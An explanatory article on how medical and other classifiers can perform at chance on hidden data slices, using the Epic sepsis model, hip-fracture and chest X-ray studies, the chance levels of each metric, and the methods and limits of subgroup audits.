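# Finding data slices where a deployed model is no better than chance

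## What it means for a model to be at chance in part of its data

Developers usually sum up a predictive model's performance in one figure, such as the share of test cases it gets right. Because this figure is an average over the whole test set, a model can score well and still do no better than guessing on some part of the data. That part may be a group that auditors already check, such as patients over 70, or it may not match any group that anyone has written down. Any model that classifies or scores its inputs can have this fault. Researchers have studied it most closely in medicine, where a worthless prediction can harm a patient even if the predictions for everyone else are good.

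A hospital model for predicting sepsis was at chance in part of its data, in a way that an ordinary audit would miss. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a logistic regression that adds up weighted entries from the patient's record and turns the sum into a risk score between 0 and 100, updated every 20 minutes. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them, or 4.9%.

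Their main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For each stay, they took the highest score the model had produced before a cutoff time, then moved the cutoff earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis stays flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
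|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that treatment had begun | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The two right-hand columns use Michigan's own alert threshold, a score of 6 or more. In the last row, 5% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, practically the same share as among all stays, so an alert at that point carried no information.

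The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). At least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria in 84.8% of the sepsis stays. Antibiotics are among the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that she suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

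The last row is defined by when the model made its predictions, not by who the patients were. The same septic patient contributes early scores to the last row and later scores to the first. A breakdown by age, sex or race would have mixed the hours before treatment with later hours in every group, and the model could have appeared to perform acceptably in all of them. Yet a warning can bring treatment forward only if it comes in the hours before treatment.

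The 0.47 needs some caution, partly because it comes from one medical centre. The middle figure of 0.62, though, is close to what other hospitals found. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis with a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Patient records also contain less information early in a stay. The median sepsis stay had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 by the time the patient met the criteria. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects how hard early prediction is, and the Epic model's steeper fall suggests that reliance on clinicians' orders explains at least some of the rest.

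Taking the highest score per stay can also bias the comparison, because a maximum over a long window tends to exceed a maximum over a short one. The comparison is fair only if septic and non-septic stays get similar windows. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that unequal windows make the AUROC hard to interpret. The imbalance made the model look better in their data, but it may have made the model look worse at Michigan, where stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours and septic patients met the criteria after a median of five. If the non-septic stays kept accumulating scores until discharge, they had many more chances to produce a high one, which would lower the AUROC.

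Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, released in 2022, that uses boosted decision trees and that hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82–0.92 for the new version over 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Counting only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order lowered the range to 0.80–0.90, with Michigan lowest. The old version's performance dropped more under the same restriction. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) repeats the before-treatment check on the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. It reports little or no drop for most cut-offs, but under one definition of sepsis, counting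 only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues got less favourable results at three other hospitals in the Boston area, using the new version without local retraining. It reached 0.86 when each stay counted once, by its highest score. It reached 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and 0.53 when they silenced repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do. The new model is clearly better than the old one, but how far above chance it is depends on what counts as a case. Figures that Epic gave Wong and colleagues show that more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

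### Slices and hidden stratification

The hours before treatment are an example of a slice, a set of cases that share some property, whether or not anyone has recorded or named it. The property can belong to the patient, the equipment or, as at Michigan, the moment of prediction. In the last case, the slice consists of predictions, not people. Slices can overlap. One chest X-ray can belong to the slice of elderly patients, the slice of images from a portable machine and the slice of images in which a cable crosses the left lung.

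Hidden stratification is the presence in a dataset of unlabelled slices on which a model performs differently. The term comes from genetics, where it refers to unrecognised variation within a population that complicates genomic analysis (Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*). Its use in medical machine learning dates to *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). The paper's starting point is that medical labels are coarse. "Lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones, which look different on a scan and call for different treatment. A developer who trains and tests on the single label never finds out whether the model misses one kind. Serious variants of a disease also tend to be rarer than mild ones,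 so missing them may have little effect on the model's average performance.

They first demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network on only the broad labels and measured its accuracy within each narrow class. Accuracy on some narrow classes was more than 30 percentage points lower than on their broad class. To rule out luck, they shuffled the narrow labels at random within each broad class, and the variation between narrow classes shrank by 66% on average.

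Three medical datasets followed, and between them the experiments supported four typical causes of a weak slice.

Low prevalence is the simplest cause of low accuracy on a slice. When researchers removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the CIFAR-100 training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. Poor labels also lower accuracy. When the researchers gave a quarter of the mountain photographs a random broad label, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%.

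On pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, a model detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity (the share of actual fractures it flags) of 98%, but its sensitivity on subtle fractures was 90%. In MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, subtle features and poor labels occurred together. The AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for abnormal images showing metal implants, and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, which is hard to see and was often mislabelled as normal.

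The fourth cause is a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the data without being the reason for it. CXR-14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, includes many cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube easily visible on an X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. It performed worse on the untreated patients, whose lives were in danger. Like the Epic model, it had learned partly from traces of a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

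Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance gaps of up to about 20% on clinically important slices. None of these slices was at chance, since the lowest AUROC was 0.76, well above 0.5. Their experiments show that large unmeasured gaps exist in ordinary, widely used datasets, but whether a model is at chance on a particular slice has to be measured in each case.

### How an average hides a slice

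A constructed example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a hospital uses a model to triage scans, flagging those that a radiologist should read first. The hospital tests it on 10,000 labelled scans, half of them positive. On 9,500 of these the model is right 92.1% of the time. The other 500 share some property that nobody has recorded, and on them it is right 50% of the time. This slice is also half positive, so a coin would do as well. The overall accuracy is

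0.95 × 92.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 90%.

The hospital sees an overall accuracy of 90%, the same figure it would see if the model were right on 90% of every kind of scan. Fixing the slice would not change that figure much. Raising the slice's accuracy from 50% to 92.1% would raise overall accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, or by about 0.4 if the slice held 100 scans instead of 500.

High overall accuracy limits the size of a slice at chance but cannot rule one out. If the model made no mistakes elsewhere, it could be guessing on 2,000 scans, a fifth of the test set, and still have an overall accuracy of 90%. At 99%, it could still be guessing on 200.

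The slice is easier to see in the model's errors than in its overall accuracy. Of the model's 1,000 mistakes, 250 fall in the slice. The model is about six times as likely to be wrong on a scan from the slice as on one from outside it. Anyone who knew which property to sort the scans by would see the problem immediately.

### What guessing would score

Calling a model "at chance" means comparing its score with the chance level, which is the score that guessing without using the input would get on the same slice. The chance level is not always 50%, because it depends on the metric and, for several common metrics, on the mix of classes in the slice.

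| Metric | Chance level | Slice with 50% positives | Slice with 10% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of the slice's larger class | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Precision (share of flagged cases that are positive) | Share of positives in the slice | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | Score from always predicting the slice's share of positives | 0.25 | 0.09 |

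Accuracy is the most misleading metric for judging whether a model is at chance. If 50 of 500 scans are positive, a model that labels every scan negative has an accuracy of 90% but misses every positive one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases that the model clears), is only 50%, because its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. Any rule that ignores the input gets the same balanced accuracy. If it flags a fraction *q* of cases, its sensitivity is *q* and its specificity is 1 − *q*, so the average is always one half. Neither sensitivity nor specificity has a chance level by itself, since a model can reach 100% on either one by giving every case the same label.

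An accuracy below the majority rate doesn't prove that a model is useless. Suppose 50 of 500 scans are positive, and a model finds 40 of them and correctly clears 385 of the 450 negative ones. Its accuracy is 85%, lower than the 90% from always answering "negative", but its balanced accuracy is about 83%. A radiologist would much rather have this model than one that misses every positive scan.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used a clustering algorithm to sort 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 slices and measured how well a model detected an enlarged heart in each. In one slice, where men with a high body mass index were over-represented, the model's accuracy was 89%, slightly above the 87% for the whole test set, but its sensitivity was only 10%. The reported rates imply that fewer than one in ten images in that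 slice were positive, so always predicting "no" would have been more than 90% accurate. The model's balanced accuracy there was about 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The reverse mistake is to read a difference in accuracy as a difference in skill. In their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for comparing slices, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a skin-cancer model and found significant differences in accuracy between groups. These came mostly from how common cancer was in each group, and the AUROCs did not differ significantly. For the same reason, they warn against comparing precision-recall curves or F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) across slices with different shares of positives. The expected calibration error, a common measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, changes with the number of cases, so a model can look badly calibrated on a slice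 merely because the slice is small.

For a model that outputs probabilities, the chance baseline is to predict the slice's base rate (its share of positives) for every case. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the base rate is *p*, predicting *p* for every case scores *p*(1 − *p*), the best score possible for a constant prediction. A Brier score of 0.10 is therefore much better than chance on a slice with 50% positives, where chance is 0.25, but worse than chance on a slice with 10% positives, where chance is 0.09.

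Language models are often tested on multiple-choice questions, where the chance level is 1/*k* for *k* options, or 25% for four options and 20% for five. This assumes that the correct answers are spread evenly across the positions. If option C is correct for 40% of the questions in a slice, always answering C scores 40%, so a model must score above 40% on that slice to be better than chance.

A model's accuracy on a slice has to be compared with the chance level for that slice's own mix of classes. The scan-triage model's test set is evenly split between classes, so the chance level for the whole set is 50%. On a slice with 10% positives, always guessing negative would be 90% accurate, so an accuracy of 88% would be worse than guessing even though it is close to the model's average.

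### Ranking across slices and within them

The chance level of the AUROC is always 0.5, but an AUROC for a whole test set can be misleading. It compares every positive case with every negative one, and many of those pairs combine cases from two slices. A model can rank those mixed pairs correctly just by recognising which slice each case comes from.

Suppose two clinics each send 1,000 scans, and 80% are positive at the first clinic and 20% at the second. A model uses only the clinic's name in the corner of the image, and gives every scan from the first clinic a score of 0.8 and every scan from the second 0.2. Within either clinic all scores tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC on the combined set is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counted as half. With probability 0.64, the positive comes from the first clinic and the negative from the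 second, and the model ranks them correctly. With probability 0.32, both come from the same clinic and tie. In the remaining 4% of pairs, the model ranks them incorrectly. The combined AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

The general rule is the same sum. An appendix to *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes it out for two groups, 0 and 1:

AUC = *p*₀(0)·*p*₁(0)·AUC₀ + *p*₀(1)·*p*₁(1)·AUC₁ + *p*₀(0)·*p*₁(1)·xAUC₁,₀ + *p*₀(1)·*p*₁(0)·xAUC₀,₁

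Here *p*₁(0) is the share of all positives that belong to group 0, *p*₀(0) is the share of all negatives that do, and *p*₁(1) and *p*₀(1) are the same shares for group 1. AUC₀ and AUC₁ are the AUCs within each group. The cross term xAUC₁,₀ is the probability that a positive from group 1 outscores a negative from group 0. When positives are concentrated in one group and negatives in the other, a single cross term has most of the weight, and the within-group AUCs can fall to 0.5 with little effect on the total. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a synthetic example from spatial statistics in which the AUC is 0.73 over a whole map but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two halves.

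Working models show milder versions of this. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a breast cancer detector trained on American and British mammograms. It scored 0.838 on the American test set and 0.892 on the British one, but 0.945 on the two combined. The British collection contained extra cancer cases, so cancer was present in 31.4% of its exams, compared with 0.9% of the American ones, and the model had learned to score British images higher. When the researchers retrained it with cancers and non-cancers drawn equally from both countries, the combined score fell to 0.920 and both separate scores rose.

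The new Epic sepsis model shows a similar pattern in data from Dutta and colleagues. Under one definition of sepsis, its AUROC was 0.85 overall, but 0.69 for patients admitted through the emergency department, 0.67 for direct admissions, and 0.60 for patients admitted after an operation. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only six of those 135,163 visits counted as sepsis. Much of the 0.85 therefore seems to come from easily distinguishing patients who went home from those who stayed. The drop was smaller under the two other definitions they tried.

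A slice can be a single person. *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.83 for predicting when participants would have suicidal thoughts. Replacing each prediction with that participant's average, which removes all information about timing, gave 0.86. The median AUROC within individuals was 0.70, so the predictions did contain some information about timing, but most of the pooled performance came from differences between participants.

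### Good ranking with useless decisions

Conversely, a model can rank the cases within a slice fairly well while its decisions there are no better than chance. Most deployed models turn a score into an action using one fixed threshold. Suppose a scanner makes every image slightly brighter, and the triage model's scores for that scanner all rise by the same amount. The order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But if even the healthy patients now score above the threshold, the model flags everyone, which gives 100% sensitivity, 0% specificity, and 50% balanced accuracy.

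Bissoto and colleagues found a slice very close to this extreme, where the enlarged-heart model had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Its accuracy was 0.61, the same as if it had always answered "yes". The AUROC was 0.67, which is low but clearly above chance. The scores therefore still held some information about which patients were ill, but applying the threshold of 0.5 discarded it.

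Balanced accuracy can mislead in this slice because the clustering algorithm used the model's own predictions as one of its inputs. Any model flags nearly all the cases to which it gives high scores, so in a slice made up of such cases its sensitivity is near 1 and its specificity near 0. Even an excellent model has a balanced accuracy of 50% among the cases it flags. It is more telling that 39% of the patients in the slice did not have the condition and that the model's scores only weakly separated them from those who did. Chance-level decisions are much stronger evidence of a fault when the property that defines a slice is independent of the model's output, such as scanner type or time of day.

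Smaller shifts of the same kind are common. Sutariya and Petersen tested how well a model recognised disease-free chest X-rays in white and Black patients. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups, but specificity did, because the shared threshold fell at a different point on each group's curve. An audit based only on AUROC would have missed this difference. Reporting only specificity might have led the developers to retrain the network, although its main problem was the threshold.

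A new threshold can fix poor decisions in a slice where the model still ranks positives above negatives well. If positives and negatives in the slice have identical score distributions, no threshold helps, because every threshold gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. An AUROC of 0.5 suggests this condition but doesn't prove it. If half the positives score above all the negatives and half score below them, the AUROC is 0.5, but a threshold just above the negatives gives a balanced accuracy of 75%. Checking a slice therefore takes at least two numbers, one for ranking and one for the decisions made at the deployed threshold.

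### Scores below chance

An AUROC under 0.5 means that the model tends to score negatives higher than positives. Often the explanation is a shortage of cases. Under one sepsis definition, Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.04 for the new Epic model among patients admitted through obstetrics. Only one of those 1,397 patients had sepsis, so the AUROC depends entirely on how that patient's score ranked against the others.

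When there are plenty of cases, a score well below chance means that the model has found a real pattern, but one that is reversed in this slice. Perhaps a feature that signals disease elsewhere signals health here, or someone has reversed the labels for one batch of data. The way cases are selected can also cause the reversal. If we keep only the positives from the second imaginary clinic and the negatives from the first, the model that reads only the clinic's name ranks every pair wrongly, and its AUROC is 0. In principle, one could invert such a model's scores and get good predictions, though it would be wiser to find out what caused the reversal first.

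Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain why the Michigan result of 0.47 fell below 0.5, since with 3,766 sepsis cases the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.48. But reversing the scores would yield only 0.53, and unequal observation windows could account for a deviation of that size. Kamran and colleagues chose the safer reading, that the model was no better than random before treatment began.

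## What an audit of pre-specified groups covers

Auditors usually check for failures hidden by a model's average performance by breaking it down by group. They choose the groups before seeing any results, most often by age, sex, race or hospital, and then check whether the model does well enough in each. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes such a procedure for medical models, and most of it carries over to other classifiers.

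### Choosing the groups and the minimum score

The easiest groups to start with are those in the first table of most medical studies, such as age, sex, ethnicity and disease severity, because the data already exist. Liu and colleagues add groups that matter for the task. For a fracture detector, these might be fractures at different points along the bone, and for a chest X-ray model, images with and without a chest drain. These labels rarely exist, so an expert has to label the cases by hand. To decide which labels are worth the effort, auditors can list the ways the model might fail and score each for severity and frequency. In one audit of a hip-fracture detector, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant the failure would occur several times a day.

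Developers should list the groups before they collect the test data. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) advises them to define the relevant subsets first, record the attributes that identify them, and collect enough cases in each. Nobody can audit an attribute that is missing from the records. The hip-fracture auditors, for example, had no data on race or ethnicity, so they could not test for differences between those groups.

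The auditor also sets the minimum acceptable score in advance, because people are tempted to accept almost any result once they have seen it. Liu and colleagues suggest that everyone with a stake in the model agree on "hard stop" levels, below which the hospital stops using the model. The minimum must be above the group's own chance level.

An audit also needs enough cases in each group. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed for software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 139 people with tuberculosis in each group. If a tenth of the people screened have the disease, that means screening about 1,400 men and 1,400 women. One study with that prevalence had 1,232 participants in total.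 By the same calculation, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets were probably too small to compare the sexes.

### Computing and comparing the scores

With the test results in hand, the auditor computes each metric separately for each group and puts an interval around it. For a proportion such as sensitivity, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which Walston and colleagues also used for their sample sizes. If the model gets a share *p* of *n* cases right, the interval runs between the two values of

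(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose the minimum sensitivity is 80%, and the model finds 43 of the 50 fractures in a group. Its sensitivity is 86%, but the interval runs from 74% to 93%, so the audit has not settled whether the group meets the minimum. If the model had found 430 of 500, the interval would run from 83% to 89%, and the group would pass. A group fails if its whole interval lies below the minimum. The AUROC is not a simple proportion, but an auditor can get an interval by redrawing the test cases at random many times and recomputing it each time, a method known as the bootstrap.

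The last step is to compare each group with the rest of the test set. Auditors often use the whole test set as the reference instead, but it includes the group itself, which makes the difference look smaller. For accuracy, or any other metric that averages over cases, a group that makes up a share *x* of the data satisfies

overall − group = (1 − *x*) × (rest − group).

If a group makes up 71% of the data, comparing it with the overall figure shows only 29% of the gap between that group and everyone else.

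The choice of metric also affects how large a gap an audit shows. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) audited a model that predicts deaths in an American intensive care unit. The model's AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.61 for all patients, 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. The chance level of the AUPRC is the share of positives, which here is the death rate: 9% for Black patients and 13% for all patients. The model therefore scored about five times its chance level both for Black patients and overall. The AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate, was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 overall. A bootstrap test found that the model performed significantly better for White patients than for Black patients, so there is probably a real gap, though a smaller one than the AUPRC suggests. The same test found no significant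 difference between men and women.

### What a group audit does well

Because the auditor fixes the groups, metric and minimum beforehand, the audit addresses a stated question, and its intervals have roughly their nominal coverage. Someone who searches hundreds of groups and reports only the worst will nearly always find an alarming result. The auditor can also plan to collect extra cases from a small group until the interval is narrow enough. Some groups should be checked regardless of the data, because the law protects them or because they have had worse care in the past.

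Testing pre-specified groups can still produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the model is equally good in all of them, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Liu and colleagues therefore treat group results as leads to confirm in a large enough sample. That approach seems right for a long list of small groups, but too cautious for two or three groups that the auditor planned for and sampled properly.

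A good example of this method is the audit of the Royal Adelaide Hospital's hip-fracture model, whose sensitivity was lower on subtle fractures. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested the model on 200 hips with fractures and 200 without, and gave the same images to radiologists. The AUROC was at least 0.988 in both sexes and every age group. It was lowest in patients over 80, but the radiologists also did slightly worse on these patients than on the whole test set, which suggests that the images were harder to read.

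The researchers then tested the model at another hospital, Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUROC remained high at 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The Stanford set had only 40 fractures, so the 95% interval for that sensitivity is wide, from about 60% to 86%, but still well below the Adelaide result. They judged the model clinically unusable there without a new threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%, though they chose the new threshold on the same images they used to test it. Auditing by hospital caught a serious fault that auditing by age and sex could have missed, but only because someone had chosen to include hospital as a group.

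### A fracture detector that age and gender could not expose

A different hip-fracture model, from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, shows how much can depend on that list. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained it on 17,587 X-rays and tested it on 5,970 others, of which 207 showed a fracture. It reached an AUROC of 0.78. From the same image features, the researchers could also identify the scanner model (AUROC 1.00) and predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79).

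These details can indirectly indicate a fracture. A patient who has fallen and cannot stand is likely to go to the emergency department, where staff may use a particular scanner and treat the order as urgent. To find out how much the model relied on such clues, Badgeley and colleagues built new test sets by pairing each fracture image with the non-fracture image most similar in certain recorded variables, without reusing any image. In a well-matched set, those variables don't help distinguish fractures from non-fractures, so a model that depends on them loses the advantage they gave it.

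| Images without a fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| A random sample | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and gender | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (also body mass index, pain and a recent fall) | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital process variables (such as scanner and order priority) | 0.52 (95% interval 0.46–0.58) |

An auditor who controlled only for age and gender would have found nothing wrong. Among patients who also had similar symptoms and had gone through a similar hospital process, the model could not reliably tell a broken hip from an intact one. The example of the two clinics shows the same effect. At Mount Sinai, the hospital process variables alone, with no image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the model.

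The matched set contained about 200 fractures, and the confidence interval does not rule out a little real skill. The best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.91, came from combining the image with every recorded variable, so the image may have held some information that the variables did not. Matching also makes the task itself harder, because the remaining patients without fractures are the ones who most resemble patients with them, and these are also the patients a doctor would most want help with. The model was also crude. It worked from images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and had seen only 572 fracture images in training, and software had inferred the labels from radiologists' notes. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about audits than about fracture detectors in general.

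When Badgeley and colleagues put the Adelaide model through the same procedure, its AUROC was 0.99 on both a random sample and the fully matched set. They offer several possible reasons why matching did not lower it. The Adelaide team had more than twice as many training images and a higher share of fractures among them, checked labels partly by hand, and first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removes markings at the edges that can identify a scanner. The test was also less complete, since the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on. An unrecorded variable could in principle explain part of the 0.99, but it would have to predict fractures very well to explain most of it.

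Even this model had a weak spot that neither the matching nor the planned groups revealed. A radiologist on the 2022 audit reviewed its ten errors and repeatedly found hips with abnormal bone, caused for example by Paget's disease, which disrupts bone renewal. The team then labelled all such hips in the test set and found six. The model was wrong on three of them, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. The Wilson interval for three out of six runs from 19% to 81%, and it understates the uncertainty because the errors themselves had suggested the group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues present the finding as a possible problem to investigate. An auditor working only from age, sex and fracture type would not have known to look for it. The weak slices of the enlarged-heart model also came from outside a list of groups, through a clustering algorithm.

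### Groups that pass separately and fail together

A model can also fail on a combination of attributes that the auditor did record. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population split evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, so it looks fair on each attribute, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. They call this fairness gerrymandering.

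The same can happen with accuracy. Suppose a triage model is tested on 10,000 scans, a tenth of them from patients over 80 and a tenth from a portable machine. Half the scans in every cell of the table are positive, so the chance level is 50% throughout.

| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | Both machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 or under** | 90% of 8,100 | 95% of 900 | 90.5% of 9,000 |
| **Over 80** | 95% of 900 | 50% of 100 | 90.5% of 1,000 |
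| **All ages** | 90.5% of 9,000 | 90.5% of 1,000 | 90.5% of 10,000 |

Audits by age and by machine each show 90.5% in both groups. But for patients over 80 on the portable machine, the model does no better than chance, and slightly better results in the neighbouring cells exactly offset the weak one. Real data would seldom balance so exactly, but a difference of a point or two would also pass most audits. Kearns and colleagues found violations of this kind after applying standard learning methods to real datasets. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes later experiments in which several common fairness techniques often equalised results on single attributes but left substantial gaps on combinations.

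With two attributes, the auditor can simply fill in the whole table, but the number of cells doubles with each yes-or-no attribute added. Badgeley and colleagues had 19 patient and process variables. If each were reduced to two values, they would define 524,288 possible cells, far more than the 23,602 X-rays in the collection. Most cells would be empty, and many of the others would hold a single image.

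Kearns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could check a very large collection of groups without going through them one at a time. They measure how badly a model treats a group by multiplying the group's share of the population by the gap between the group's rate and the overall rate. The rate can be the share of people the model accepts, or the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. The model passes if the product is below a chosen limit for every group in the collection.

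Finding a group that breaks the limit is provably essentially as hard as a problem called weak agnostic learning. In that problem, each data point has a yes-or-no label. If some rule in a given family predicts the labels better than chance by a clear margin, the task is to find a rule in the family that beats chance. "Agnostic" means that no rule has to fit the labels perfectly.

Suppose a model accepts half of all applicants, but 70% of a group that makes up a fifth of the population, and therefore 45% of everyone else. Someone who guesses "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for the rest will be right 58% of the time. So a group with an unusual rate gives a rule that predicts the model's decisions better than a coin flip, and such a rule identifies a group with an unusual rate. To audit false positives, the auditor keeps only the truly negative cases. Every positive prediction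 among these is an error, so the task becomes predicting the model's mistakes from the group attributes.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple families of rules such as "over 80 and female and on a portable machine". Under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the group on which the model fails in every dataset. Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data, because the number of cases needed to estimate the rates grows far more slowly than the number of groups.

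Ordinary methods such as logistic regression and boosting often learn well in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case, and an auditor can use them to predict a model's errors. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regressions on a dataset about crime in American communities, covering groups defined by 18 protected attributes. Anyone can verify a group the search finds by counting the model's errors in it, preferably on fresh cases, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group. *Distribution specific auditing for subgroup fairness* (2024) notes that no efficient general algorithm is known and studies what is possible when the data follow certain well-behaved distributions. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), most of the progress since has been on lists of groups short enough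 to check one by one.

Kearns and colleagues also weight each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's size, so an audit can miss a small slice where the model is at chance. A group that makes up 1% of the population and is 50 points off the overall rate scores 0.005, the same as a group that makes up half the population and is one point off. If we apply the measure to accuracy in the table above, the patients over 80 on the portable machine score only about 0.004, so an audit with a limit of 0.01 would pass this model. Some weighting of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of cases, and any imperfect model fails completely on the "group" of cases it gets wrong.

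### How seldom developers report group results

For many products, the published evidence lacks even a basic breakdown of performance by sex, age or race. Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology, searching up to November 2024. Of these studies, 392 described the make-up of the test set by sex, age or race. Only 77 studies, 14% of the total, also reported the model's performance for the same groups, and they covered 52 of the products. Eight studies gave both patient numbers and performance by race or ethnicity.

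The review found no clear sign of improvement over the years and no clear link to manufacturer funding. A single author designed and carried out the review, so it may have missed some studies. Manufacturers may also have run group audits that they never published, since regulators do not require them to publish the evidence they submit for approval. A hospital choosing a product can't rely on the possibility that such audits exist.

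Walston and colleagues give a formula for how bad an unreported result could be. Let *S* be the overall accuracy or sensitivity, and *x* the group's share of the cases. The worst outcome for the group is that all of the model's errors fall within it, which gives

*S*min = 1 − (1 − *S*)/*x*.

They apply it to Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray product with an average sensitivity of 84% across the studies they found. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so the lowest possible sensitivity for women is 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of the cases, the formula gives a negative number, which means the sensitivity could be zero. Strictly, *x* should be the group's share of the patients who have the disease, because sensitivity is measured only on those patients. If women made up only 35% of them, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be 54%.

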